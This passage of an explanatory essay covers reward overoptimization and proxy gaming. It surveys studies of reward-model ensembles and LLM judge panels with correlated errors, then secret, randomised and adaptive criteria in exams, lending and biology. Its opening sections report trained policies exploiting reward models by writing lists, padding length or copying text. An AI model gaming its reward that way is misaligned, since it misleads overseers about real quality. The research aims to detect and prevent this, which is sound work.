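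In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models ended with gold scores up to about 30% higher than single models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. The worst-case and disagreement-penalty rules showed no overoptimization, but averaging the models' scores still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy.

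Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The worst-case and disagreement-penalty rules reduced it, but eliminated it only when the researchers added a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, for drifting from the starting model. This penalty had no noticeable effect on performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which also held back useful learning. In reinforcement learning, then, the ensemble helped mainly by allowing a much smaller KL penalty.

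The models' scores also gave direct evidence that the policy was exploiting individual models. With noisy labels, training on the mean increased the variance between the five models' scores by a factor of about 2.5, while training with the disagreement penalty increased it by only about 20%.

These results are encouraging, but the design leaves out an important source of shared error. Human judges' shared taste for long or flattering answers would affect every reward model in an ensemble. In this experiment, the gold model defines what counts as a good answer, so any such bias in it would count as part of the goal. The flipped labels don't introduce a shared bias either, because they are random. Gao and colleagues describe the gap between the labels and what people really want as the main limitation of their design, and Coste and colleagues' version has the same limitation.

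### Ensembles that differ in pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google trained reward models on real human preferences and got less favorable results. They also asked which differences between ensemble members matter. A reward model usually begins as a language model pretrained on a huge body of text, which developers then fine-tune on a much smaller set of human comparisons. The researchers pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times for each task. This gave them 25 reward models per task and size, in five groups that each shared the same pretraining.

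The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their scores diverged when the researchers used them to select or train for high-scoring answers. When one model scored an answer highest among several, models with the same pretraining tended to overrate that answer too, while models from other pretraining runs rated it significantly lower.

A likely reason is that many ways of scoring answers fit the human comparisons equally well but differ on unfamiliar answers. The features of text that a model learned in pretraining partly determine which of these it ends up with. Five members fine-tuned from the same pretrained model start with the same features, so they are likely to score unfamiliar answers in similar ways. Pretraining with a new random seed is enough to change those features, because the seed affects the model's initial parameters and the sample of text it learns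 from.

The benefit showed up in a test on summaries of Reddit posts. With the largest reward models, summaries chosen by an ensemble of five models from different pretraining runs beat the starting model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning and 85.3% for the average single model. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons, so it may have shared some of the ensemble's errors. With PaLM 2, another language model, as the judge, ensembles still did better, but reinforcement learning showed more overoptimization.

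Even the more diverse ensembles did nothing to stop some tricks. Policies trained to be helpful assistants wrote roughly 50% of their answers as lists under the ensemble, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparison data. Policies trained to summarize Reddit posts wrote summaries that were twice as long and copied more of the original. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong. All the members of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so combining their scores did not prevent them.

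These are shared tricks like those that defeat redundant cues in the two-effort model. They also help explain why Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between the rules for combining scores, with the mean usually the best or close to it. The cautious rules depend on disagreement between ensemble members, and the members agreed about lists and length. Lists were uncommon in the comparison data, and the policy ended up writing summaries whose length was far from typical of that data. Ensembles are known to underestimate their uncertainty about examples so far from their training data.

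### Cheaper ensembles

Running five reward models takes about five times as much memory and computation as running one, so researchers have looked for ways to share parts between them. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares two methods. A reward model consists of a large body, which turns the text into a list of numbers, and a small final layer, or head, which turns those numbers into a score. If the body has M parameters and the head has L, k separate models need k(M + L) parameters. In the first method, the models share a body but have separate heads, so they need only M + kL. Zhang and colleagues worried that this would make the members too similar, so the second method also gives each member a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, that slightly changes how the body works. With A parameters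 per adapter, the total is M + kL + kA.

Policies trained with the adapter version scored 4.35 on a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, compared with 4.20 for the version with separate heads only. Each score had a margin of error of about 0.1, so the advantage is uncertain. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) found that three heads on a shared body did about as well as three separate reward models when the lowest of the three scores was the reward.

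Weight averaging takes even less compute after training. Developers fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained model, then average their parameters into a single model that takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. *UMM-RM*, a 2025 paper on merging the parts of a reward model, reviews this and other variants and notes that averaging parameters can make scores more reliable on unfamiliar data. But the developers have only one score per answer, so they can no longer penalize disagreement between models or take the lowest score.

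All these methods save money by having the ensemble members share one pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the most useful kind of diversity came from differences in pretraining, which these methods give up. Three heads can match three separate models, perhaps partly because the separate models usually share their pretraining too and so differ little.

### Correlated errors across language models

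Developers can also ask several existing language models to judge an answer, and such panels are now common in evaluation. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the judges are far from independent, even when they come from different companies, so a panel may not improve on separate pretraining runs as much as one might expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that language models used as judges overestimate the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own provider. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar.

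In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the equivalent number above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the independent judges.

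*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared weaker and stronger judges at picking the better of two answers. The judges in the table were all language models, and the first group used five small models with two prompts each. All the figures come from the same 400 pairs of answers.

| Judges | Number | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
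|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models and five small ones | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three strongest judges came from different companies, but together they were equivalent to less than one and a half independent judges. Mixing strong and weak judges made the errors more independent, but the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three strong judges alone. Independence is therefore a poor goal by itself, since a judge that guesses at random is perfectly independent but adds no information.

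Some of the measured correlation could come from wrong reference labels, because good judges will all disagree with them. Suppose 5% of the labels were wrong and judges otherwise made independent mistakes on 3% of the pairs. Each judge would then seem about 92% accurate, and the judges' apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.6. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among the small models. But the small models err on more than a third of the pairs, so wrong labels make up a much smaller part of their apparent errors. Kohli's result is harder to explain this way because 100 people judged each item.

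*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors across different types of judge. It compared general language models with more specialized models that grade work against a list of criteria, and the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one specialized model. Possible causes include shared training, overly literal reading and unstated conventions among the human raters, but the data could not separate them.

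These studies measure errors on ordinary answers that nobody had optimized to fool the judges. A high correlation between the judges' errors is a bad sign, but a low one would not be very reassuring, since a policy may find a trick that works on all the judges and hardly ever appears in ordinary answers.

### Panels as a training reward

The more direct test is to train a policy against a varied panel and see whether overoptimization still occurs. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) did this with school mathematics problems. Four small language models from different families judged each solution, and the reward was the average log-probability they assigned to the verdict "Yes". The reward was smoother than with one judge, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising.

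This is strong evidence that using different model families doesn't prevent overoptimization on its own, but weaker evidence about how well the best possible panel would work. One of the four judges was the model being trained, and the experiment averaged the judges' scores, so the policy could increase its reward by getting a much too high score from a single judge. A more cautious rule for combining the scores might have delayed the decline.

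However, the choice of rule made little difference in an experiment by Afrin and Shihab. They used five judges to choose among up to 32 solutions to similar mathematics problems. The panel chose a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average, and its scores were less inflated. None of the five alternatives to the plain mean, including the minimum and a disagreement penalty, clearly beat it at choosing correct solutions. Only 3% of the language model's solutions were correct, which left little room for any rule to show an advantage.

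*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models from different training runs reduces the damage from optimizing an imperfect proxy. But as the number of runs grows, the average approaches the mean of all the reward models that the training procedure could produce. If those models tend to overvalue length, the average will too.

### How much independence ensembles provide

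The reward models in an ensemble are independent enough that exploiting one model's quirks gains the policy less, but the policy can still find tricks that work on all of them. In the two-effort example that combined separate tricks (ease 4) with a shared one (ease 1), real work makes up 17% of a single model's score and 36% of the average score of five models. If longer training raises the ease of the shared trick to 4, real work's share under the ensemble falls back to 17%. The ensemble has then delayed overoptimization, which is useful if the developers stop training in time.

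A bird's feathers and its dance can be separate tests of health because they depend on different processes in its body. Reward models usually have much more in common, because they score the same answer, were trained on similar text, and often have training labels that reflect the same human preferences. Separate pretraining removes some of this overlap, and using models from different companies may remove more, but the evidence from AI judges suggests that a lot remains.

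A more independent cue would have to come from a different kind of process, such as running a program to see whether it works or checking a calculation exactly. Padding an answer doesn't help it pass such a check. But these checks also have loopholes, and many tasks, such as giving advice or summarizing an argument, have no exact check. Ensembles are most needed for those tasks, but on them the members are especially likely to share the biases of the people whose judgments they learned from.

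## Secret, randomised and rotating criteria

A regulator that cannot find enough independent cues can still limit what agents know about the ones it has. It can keep a fixed criterion secret, as credit-scoring companies do with their formulas. It can also publish a set of criteria and pick one at random after the agents have acted, so that they know everything that might count but can't be certain what will. Or it can replace the criterion on a schedule, which leaves agents less time to learn how to game it. School exams often combine all three methods, with secret questions that sample a wide syllabus and change every year.

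### How much gaming each device prevents

Suppose the regulator in the two-effort model has m cues and pays b for each unit of just one of them, which it picks at random once the agent has finished. As with an announced average of the cues, the agent's expected reward is

b[(e + h₁) + (e + h₂) + … + (e + hₘ)]/m,

so an agent that cares only about this expected reward still games each cue by kb/m. The draw saves the regulator the expense of measuring the other m − 1 cues, but it deters no extra gaming. It also gives up the benefit of averaging out noise.

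A fixed secret cue has the same effect as long as the agent thinks each of the m cues is equally likely to count. If the agent learns which cue counts, it can put all its gaming effort into that one.

| Criterion (b = 1, k = 4 for each cue) | Gaming in the score | Real work's share |
|---|---|---|
| One announced cue | 4 | 20% |
| Announced average of four cues | 1 | 50% |
| One of four published cues, drawn after the agent acts | 1 | 50% |
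| One secret cue, with four equally plausible | 1 | 50% |
| The same secret cue after a leak | 4 | 20% |
| A new cue, before anyone has learned to game it | 0 | 100% |

Secrecy works better when agents can't tell which cues might be measured. If they think 16 cues are equally plausible, gaming adds only 0.25 to the score and real work makes up 80% of the score, even though the regulator measures a single cue. If the regulator published a list of 16 cues, it would have to be ready to measure any of them.

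An agent's dislike of risk can also reduce gaming, but only if some cues are easier to game than others. If they are equally easy, the agent games them equally and gets the same score whichever is drawn. Suppose the four values of k are 13, 1, 1 and 1. An agent that ignores risk games the easy cue by 3.25 and the others by 0.25 each, so it scores 4.25 if the easy cue is drawn and 1.25 otherwise. An agent that dislikes this uncertainty evens out its gaming. In the extreme case, it games every cue by about 0.33, and real work's share rises from 50% to 75%, as it does when the regulator pays for the weakest cue.

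### Exams that sample a syllabus

In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) trace the idea of using uncertainty against gaming to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would have to study the whole field if they didn't know which part the examiners would test. In 2004, Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood used the analogy of unseen exams to argue for more randomness in how the English health service assessed its hospitals, which were gaming a published list of indicators.

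Whether keeping exam questions secret makes students learn more depends on how hard they find learning. Suppose a syllabus has 100 topics and the exam has 20 questions, each on a different topic and each worth 10 units of benefit to a student who can answer it. If the questions are secret, each topic has a one in five chance of appearing, so learning it brings an expected benefit of 2 units. A student who needs 1 unit of effort to learn a topic, measured on the same scale, will learn all 100, but one who needs 5 will learn none. If the examiner announces the 20 topics, learning each of them brings 10 units, so both students learn those 20 and nothing else.

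The economist Edward Lazear concludes in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006) that schools should tell students who find learning difficult exactly what the test requires, but use a vaguer standard for more able students. He compares this to policing speeding. When there are only a few officers, keeping their locations secret may deter nobody, but drivers will at least slow down where they know an officer is waiting. Secrecy can work for slower learners too if the stakes are high enough, because they will then study every topic that might be tested.

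The secret exam gives students the same incentives as a test of all 100 topics with a fifth of the weight on each, which is consistent with the finding that a random draw deters no more gaming than an announced average. It needs only 20 questions, and for fast learners it works better than an announced test of 20 topics. As Ederer and colleagues point out, Lazear assumes that the examiner can't test everything and that students know nothing relevant that the examiner doesn't.

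Sampling broadens learning only if students and teachers can't predict the sample. *“Teaching to the Test” in the NCLB Era* examined mathematics and reading tests from three US states under No Child Left Behind, a 2002 law that imposed consequences on schools based on test results. The tests predictably emphasized some parts of the curriculum and consistently left out others, and a few standards often accounted for a large fraction of the points. Students did better on questions about frequently tested standards. This would happen if teachers had concentrated on those standards, but also if the tests favored material that schools would have stressed anyway.

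Sampling also creates unfairness. A candidate who knows 60 of the 100 topics can expect 60% on the exam, but luck will typically move the result by about 10 percentage points either way with 20 questions, and by about 21 with five. If two equally good candidates know different topics, the one whose topics come up may get the job.

### Paying by the toss of a coin

Ederer and colleagues work out when an employer gains from hiding how it will weigh two tasks. The employer wants a balance of both, but each employee finds one task harder, and only the employee knows which. Employees game the contract by neglecting the harder task. If the employer knew which task was harder, it could restore the balance by paying more for it. Without that knowledge, it can offer a choice of contracts, but any contract that pays extra for one task will also attract employees who find that task easy. Ederer and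 colleagues prove that no menu of announced linear contracts gets both kinds of employee to work on both tasks.

In their alternative, the employer commits before the work begins to two pay formulas, one favoring each task, and to choosing between them at random after the work is done. An employee who does only the easy task might earn very little, and can insure against this by doing some of each.

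How far the employee goes depends on aversion to risk. Suppose pay depends entirely on the task that the coin picks, at a rate β, and the harder task takes λ times as much effort per unit. If the employee is risk-averse enough to do both tasks, the gap between the amounts of work on the two is

ln(λ)/(rβ),

where r measures risk aversion. With λ = 1.2 and β = 1, an employee with r = 4 does 0.23 units of the easier task and 0.19 of the harder one. At r = 1 the figures are 0.31 and 0.12. An employee who doesn't mind risk does 0.5 units of the easier task and none of the harder one, just as under an announced contract that pays equally for both.

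The coin toss makes the employee's income less certain, so the employer has to pay more on average to keep the job attractive. Ederer and colleagues find that a well-designed coin toss still beats every menu of announced linear contracts in three situations: when one task is only slightly harder than the other, when the employee is very risk-averse and the measurements are accurate, and when random errors in the two measurements are either small or closely correlated. An announced contract is better if the employer knows which task is harder, if the employee is not risk-averse enough, or if balance between the tasks matters too little. Their model allows only linear pay. A sufficiently elaborate announced contract could do better in principle, but they doubt employees would understand it.

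The result supports Bevan and Hood's argument only if hospitals dislike risk, as they assumed, and only if the health service can bear the resulting costs. For example, a hospital with an unpredictable budget might spend less on new equipment. Students usually can't demand compensation for the risk in an exam, so they bear it themselves.

### When secrecy hurts the regulator

Everything so far assumes that honest agents do well whether or not they know the criterion. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) shows what can happen when this is false. In its example, a bank expects loan applicants to game its approval rule by improving their figures, so it sets the bar higher than it otherwise would. Applicants who would repay then have to improve their figures too, and they can't tell by how much if they don't know where the bar is.

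In one of their simulations, applicants' honest scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those whose honest score is 0 or more would repay. Raising one's score by 1 costs 1, and approval is worth 2 more than denial, so applicants will raise their scores by up to 2. The ideal bar is therefore 2. If everyone knows the bar, applicants with honest scores between 0 and 2 raise them to exactly 2, and the bank approves everyone who would repay and no one else.

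Now suppose applicants think the bar is 1.9 when it is actually 2. Only 0.6% of applicants have honest scores between the two, but the bank wrongly rejects about 48% of all applicants. Those with honest scores between 0 and 1.9 raise them to 1.9 and fail, and those between 1.9 and 2 fail because they see no need to raise theirs. Overestimating the bar does less harm. If applicants think it is 2.1, the only good borrowers who fail are those with honest scores between 0 and 0.1, about 4% of applicants, who wrongly conclude that raising their scores enough for approval isn't worth it.

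In the simulation, each applicant estimated the bar from a sample of the bank's earlier decisions. Secrecy raised the bank's error rate by about 50 percentage points when the samples were very small, and by about 30 when they contained 100 or more decisions. Ghalme and colleagues call this increase the price of opacity. They prove that it is positive whenever the share of applicants whose outcome changes under secrecy is more than twice the error rate under disclosure. Each changed outcome either corrects a mistake the bank would have made under disclosure or creates a new one. The corrections can't outnumber the original mistakes, so if there are more than twice as many changes as original mistakes, most of the changes are new mistakes.

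They also simulated gaming on 20,222 records from Prosper, an online lending platform. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw few past decisions and by about 4 when they saw 4,096. It especially harmed people with few informative contacts. One simulated applicant would have received a loan with her original figures, but nearly all the people she could learn from had been denied, so she changed her figures and was denied.

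This isn't a general case against secrecy, because the bank in the model hides its rule but sets its threshold as if applicants knew it. If the bank knew what applicants believed, it could adjust the threshold accordingly. Even with its mistaken assumption, secrecy sometimes reduces its errors. But a regulator that hides its rule has to guess how agents will respond, and a small misunderstanding among the agents can lead the regulator to make a large error.

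A regulator can also disclose part of its criterion. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) studies regulators that give agents true but incomplete information, such as a technology firm that tells job candidates to expect questions about lists and binary trees. Suppose the firm will ask about one of ten topics and hires anyone who has prepared it. Preparing is harder for weak candidates, so they will prepare a topic only if it has at least a 60% chance of coming up, while good candidates will do so at 15%. If the firm gives no hint, each topic has a 10% chance of coming up, so nobody prepares and the firm hires nobody. If it names the topic, everyone prepares. If it narrows the list to three, each topic has a 33% chance of coming up, so good candidates prepare all three and weak ones prepare none.

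Any shortlist of two to six topics would work here, but the firm can know that only if it has a fair idea of the candidates' costs and beliefs. Cohen and colleagues prove that finding the best hint is computationally intractable when agents' prior beliefs can take any form, but also give efficient methods for some simple cases.

### Leaks, insiders and discretion

A secret criterion works only until agents discover it, and they can often learn a lot about it from decisions based on it. In Germany, volunteers collected people's credit records to try to reverse-engineer the formula of SCHUFA, the country's main credit-scoring company.

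A search engine's goal is to show people relevant pages. The proxy is a page's score under the ranking algorithm, and the agents are websites that gain from appearing near the top. Retailers asked Google to be more open about its algorithm, but Google became more secretive in response to manipulation, according to a 2011 trade article cited by Ederer and colleagues. Website owners can still keep changing a page and checking whether it rises, so the ranking reveals some of the criteria.

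In May 2024, about 2,500 pages of Google's internal documentation on search became public. They listed more than 14,000 attributes that its systems could store, including measures of users' clicks and of a site's overall authority. Google representatives had denied or played down the role of these measures. Google confirmed that the documents were genuine but warned against drawing conclusions from incomplete or outdated information. The leak gave outsiders a more accurate list of plausible cues but not their weights, and some of the attributes may not have affected rankings at all. Outsiders can't easily tell whether gaming increased afterwards, because they would need a measure of relevance separate from the rankings.

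Partial leaks are unfair in a way that full disclosure isn't, because a company that can afford to run thousands of experiments or hire a former Google engineer learns more than a small shop does. The simulated loan applicants with few contacts were at a similar disadvantage. Secrecy may therefore reduce total gaming but concentrate its rewards among the best-informed agents, who aren't necessarily the best by any other standard.

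Secrecy also makes it harder to catch a regulator that judges badly or dishonestly. In a commentary published with John and colleagues' article, David Haig argues that clearer criteria give agents more opportunities for corruption but give regulators fewer. As a university teacher, he finds that weaker students press for detailed rubrics that would limit his freedom of judgment. A student who knows exactly what earns a mark can aim for that and skip the rest, but can also show that a teacher has marked unfairly. Haig adds that teachers can game their own assessments, because administrators rely on student evaluations, which depend on grades. Teachers and students therefore trade good grades for good evaluations.

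For bonuses, Haig recommends telling people the general goal without saying too much about the measures. This is similar to the partial disclosure that Cohen and colleagues recommend. Knowing the goal helps people who want to do the job well. Publishing every criterion can also narrow what a regulator examines. In another commentary on the article, Wendy Higgins and colleagues argue that psychologists judge the validity of their tests by evidence that is easy to report and neglect harder questions of theory.

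The *U.S. News* law school ranking used published weights, and law schools responded by cutting full-time places to raise their students' median test scores and by creating temporary jobs for their own graduates. In 2010 *U.S. News* signalled that it would stop fully disclosing key details of its method. Hiding these details makes the ranking harder to game, but also makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find.

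### Replacing the criterion on a schedule

Rotating the criterion limits how long agents can benefit from discovering it. Suppose agents take a year to learn to game a new cue, after which k is 4, and the regulator replaces the cue every two years. With b = 1, an agent does 1 unit of real work each year and adds 4 to its score by gaming in the second year only. Real work then makes up 33% of the total score over the two years, compared with 20% once agents have learned to game a cue that never changes. Replacing the cue every year would prevent gaming altogether.

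Rotation works only if the new criterion makes old tricks useless. If the regulator alternates between two cues and agents remember how to game both, rotation achieves nothing after the first cycle. Publishing a timetable of future criteria is no better, since agents can prepare in advance. Rotation therefore needs a supply of new criteria that are still informative about the goal, and the best ones may soon run out. A fixed schedule may also discard a cue that nobody is gaming, or keep one for months after agents have learned to game it. A regulator that responds to detected gaming can time its changes better.

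Changing a test often also makes its scores hard to compare. If average marks rise from one year to the next, the students may be better or the questions may be easier. Exam boards and testing companies often deal with this by repeating some questions. If this year's students do better on the repeated questions, the testers infer that they are more able and adjust scores on the rest of the test to match. But the repeated questions don't rotate, so this method depends on keeping them secret. If they leak, students do better on them without being more able, and the adjustment inflates everyone's score. Makers of AI benchmarks who keep some questions private or replace them regularly face the same trade-off between keeping scores comparable and limiting the damage from leaks.

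### Chance and variety in biology

Keeping a criterion secret offers little protection against natural selection. Peacocks don't need to know what peahens prefer, because every mating reveals a little of the criterion and selection accumulates this information over many generations. In AI training, reinforcement learning can likewise push a policy towards whatever the reward model favours, using only the reward model's scores. Randomising and varying the criteria can still help, because even many generations of selection can't adapt a population to the outcome of a fair draw.

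Meiosis, the kind of cell division that produces eggs and sperm, is such a draw. Most animal cells carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and meiosis puts one of the two into each egg or sperm. A gene could spread by helping the body reproduce, which is analogous to real work, or by getting into more than half of the eggs or sperm, which is analogous to gaming. A fair draw blocks the second route. Walter Sutton suggested in 1903 that chromosomes line up by chance before they separate, but he couldn't tell the two members of a pair apart. Ten years later, as *Flavors of Non-Random Meiotic Segregation of Autosomes and Sex Chromosomes* recounts, Estella Eleanor Carothers found a grasshopper chromosome pair whose members looked different, and each member travelled with the sex chromosome about equally often.

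*Meiosis solved the problem of gerrymandering* (Ågren, Haig and McCoy, 2022) compares the reshuffling of genes in meiosis with the redrawing of voting districts. To prevent gerrymandering, which is drawing district boundaries to favor a party or politician, it proposes that randomizing algorithms redraw the boundaries often. A politician who can't predict the next map has less to gain from bending the rules to suit the present one. The paper also compares meiosis to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what position they will have in it.

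Meiosis also changes which genes are inherited together, because paired chromosomes exchange segments through crossing over. Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* that a gene's success therefore can't depend on the presence of a particular partner gene. Selection favors genes that work well in many combinations. This is closer to a changing exam than the draw between two copies is, since each generation tests a gene alongside a different set of genes.

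Some genes bias the draw in their own favour, which is called meiotic drive. Meiosis in females usually produces one egg, and the remaining genetic material goes into small cells that die. *The evolutionary significance of meiotic drive* (Searle and de Villena, 2022) describes how one version of a gene can end up in the egg more often than its rival. Crossing over provides some defence because many drive systems need two genes to work together, for example one that disables sperm and another that protects its carriers. If crossing over separates them, the first can end up disabling sperm that carry it. *Genetic scrambling as a defence against meiotic drive* (Haig and Grafen, 1991) uses a model to show that selection favours genes that increase crossing over because they break up such systems. Randomisation thus depends on agents being unable to influence the draw, and in meiosis this takes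 continuing defence because new drive systems keep arising.

Variety among regulators can protect them, as it does for village weavers. Diederik cuckoos in Africa lay their eggs in the nests of these birds, which throw out eggs that look too different from their own. Each female weaver lays eggs of a consistent colour and pattern, but the eggs of different females range from white to blue-green and may be plain or speckled. A female cuckoo can't change the look of her eggs to suit each nest. If there were ten equally common types of weaver egg, a cuckoo egg that perfectly matched one type would pass in only about a tenth of nests, unless the cuckoo could pick out the right ones. The cuckoo may be able to see the weaver's eggs, so the defence doesn't depend on secrecy. Websites face much less variety, because a single search engine handles most searches and a trick that works on it works almost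 everywhere.

There is good evidence that cuckoos help maintain this variety. People took village weavers to Mauritius and Hispaniola, where there are no diederik cuckoos. The biologist David Lahti reported in 2005 that the eggs there had come to vary less between females and more within each clutch, which would make a foreign egg harder to recognize. One would expect both changes once the weavers no longer needed distinctive eggs.

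## Regulators that adapt faster than the agents they judge

A regulator that changes its proxy in response to gaming, instead of on a schedule, has to keep up with the gaming. McCoy and Haig hold that honest assessment is possible as long as the examiner stays one step ahead of the examinee. More precisely, a proxy stays informative if the regulator corrects it before gaming makes up much of the score and each correction removes as much gaming as has built up since the last one.

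In the two-effort model, suppose that k, the ease of gaming, starts at 0.25 and doubles every period as agents learn, until a correction resets it to 0.25.

| Periods since the last reset | Ease of gaming (k) | Real work's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 4 | 20% |
| 5 | 8 | 11% |

A regulator that resets after two periods keeps the share of real work at 50% or more, whereas one that resets after five lets it fall to 11%. If the agents learned twice as fast, the regulator would have to reset after one period to keep the share at 50% or more.

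Frequent corrections can still fail if many of the old tricks survive them. Suppose each correction only halves k and the regulator makes one every two periods. Then k reaches 1 before the first correction, 2 before the second and 4 before the third, and real work's share falls from 50% to 33% to 20%. The regulator would have to correct its proxy every period to stop k from growing over time.

### Ways to correct a proxy

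A regulator can demand more of the same proxy, add a new test, or keep the old signal but treat it as evidence of something else. The best time to act depends on which of these it chooses.

Raising a threshold works best after nearly every agent has adopted the trick it is meant to counter, which is the reverse of what the speed claim suggests. For example, suppose females accept males with a redness of at least 100, which only healthy males reach without the feather structure that makes males look 25% redder. While only half of the males have the structure, no threshold can separate the healthy from the sick, because a sick male with a natural redness of 90 looks like 112.5, redder than a healthy male of 105 who lacks it. Once every male has the structure, a threshold of 125 selects exactly the males that a threshold of 100 used to.

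Dwarf mongooses may have gone through something similar. They spend longer investigating higher scent marks, which suggest a bigger animal, and most of them now do a handstand to mark higher. McCoy and Haig suggest that such a trick misleads while only some males can do it, and that mark height reflects body size again once they all can. Height is still an imperfect guide, though, because undersized males mark higher than their size would predict.

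Adding a test works best early, while the feather trick is still spreading. A test of dancing can then tell sick males with red feathers from healthy males with dull ones, until males can fake the dance too.

A regulator can reinterpret a signal when producing it happens to require a quality the regulator cares about. Sea lamprey larvae release a substance that originally served as a cue for migration. Males came to produce it too, which attracted females without showing anything about the males. But larger males in better condition could make more of it, so females could use the amount to judge them. Selection then favoured males that made more, and production in their livers rose up to 8,000-fold. Small males now have disproportionately large livers and produce more of the substance, so the signal may be misleading females again.

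### The hormone race in pregnancy

The best-documented proxy race in biology may be the one between human embryos and their mothers. The mother's body is the regulator, the embryo is the agent, and the goal is a healthy child. Pregnancy uses a lot of a mother's resources, so if an embryo is unlikely to thrive, her body saves more by ending the pregnancy early. At least 22% of human embryos, and perhaps more than 70%, die in the first month after conception.

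The proxy is a hormone. After ovulation, the ruptured follicle in the ovary becomes the corpus luteum, a temporary gland that secretes progesterone. Without progesterone, the lining of the uterus breaks down, so an embryo depends on the corpus luteum until about the seventh week, when the placenta makes enough progesterone by itself. The mother's pituitary gland keeps the corpus luteum working by secreting luteinizing hormone (LH), but the corpus luteum's need for LH rises rapidly. If nothing else supports the corpus luteum, menstruation begins about two weeks after ovulation and carries away any embryo.

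Human embryos help sustain pregnancy by secreting chorionic gonadotropin (CG), a close imitation of luteinizing hormone (LH), into the mother's blood. McCoy and Haig conjecture that CG began as a simple way of cheating. In their account, a mother's body could once end a pregnancy by withdrawing LH, but an embryo that supplied a substitute could survive whether or not it was healthy. Monkeys and apes evolved such a hormone, and the horse family did so independently.

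The forgery could later become informative because CG is difficult to make. It is a protein with sugars attached, so an embryo that produces a lot of it must at least be able to build proteins and attach sugars to them. If the corpus luteum needs more hormone than a weak embryo can supply, the amount of CG becomes a test of the embryo's condition. On McCoy and Haig's account, mothers evolved such a test, as the LH requirement came to rise steeply after ovulation, far above its ancestral level. Mammals whose embryos don't make CG show no such rise, which is some evidence that the two are connected.

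Embryos then evolved ways to raise CG without being any healthier. One was to carry more copies of the gene for the part of CG that distinguishes it from LH. A single set of human chromosomes has six copies, and a rhesus macaque's has three. Until the extra copies spread to every embryo, embryos with more of them had an unfair advantage. Embryos also evolved a longer-lasting hormone. LH has a half-life of about 25 minutes in the blood, but CG has an extra tail that gives it a half-life of at least 11 hours. At the same rate of production, a hormone with that half-life builds up to more than 25 times the concentration. Horse CG evolved a similar tail.

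McCoy and Haig infer that mothers responded by becoming less sensitive to the hormone, which favoured embryos that made still more. Each trick spread to all embryos, and the threshold then rose. Because the trick no longer gave any embryo an advantage over the others, the higher threshold could again separate stronger embryos from weaker ones, but embryos now have to make enormous amounts of hormone to pass it.

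The signal does seem to carry information today. *Natural selection in utero induced by mass layoffs* (Catalano, Margerison-Zilko and colleagues, 2012) reports that a low level of CG predicts miscarriage better than other candidate signals do. The researchers also tested whether the threshold rises when mothers are under stress. Male fetuses tend to produce less CG and are more often near the threshold, so if it rises, the boys who survive should have had higher CG in the womb. In data on about two million California births, from 71 monthly groups of conceptions, median CG was higher among boys whose mothers had been about 18 to 24 weeks pregnant when employers announced unexpectedly many mass layoffs.

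The result is suggestive but not strong, because the theory allowed for an effect in either of two months of layoff data and the effect appeared in only one. The result also concerns how a mother's body responds within a single pregnancy. That response is much faster than evolution, but it isn't evidence that thresholds evolved in response to gaming.

Mothers and embryos evolve over the same generations, because every mother was once an embryo. So even if McCoy and Haig have the history right, mothers didn't adapt faster than embryos. The case shows that a regulator can keep a proxy informative by adapting as fast as the agents it judges, provided that it can tolerate an inflated signal that takes a lot of resources to produce, and that each trick eventually spreads to all the agents.

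### A rival explanation

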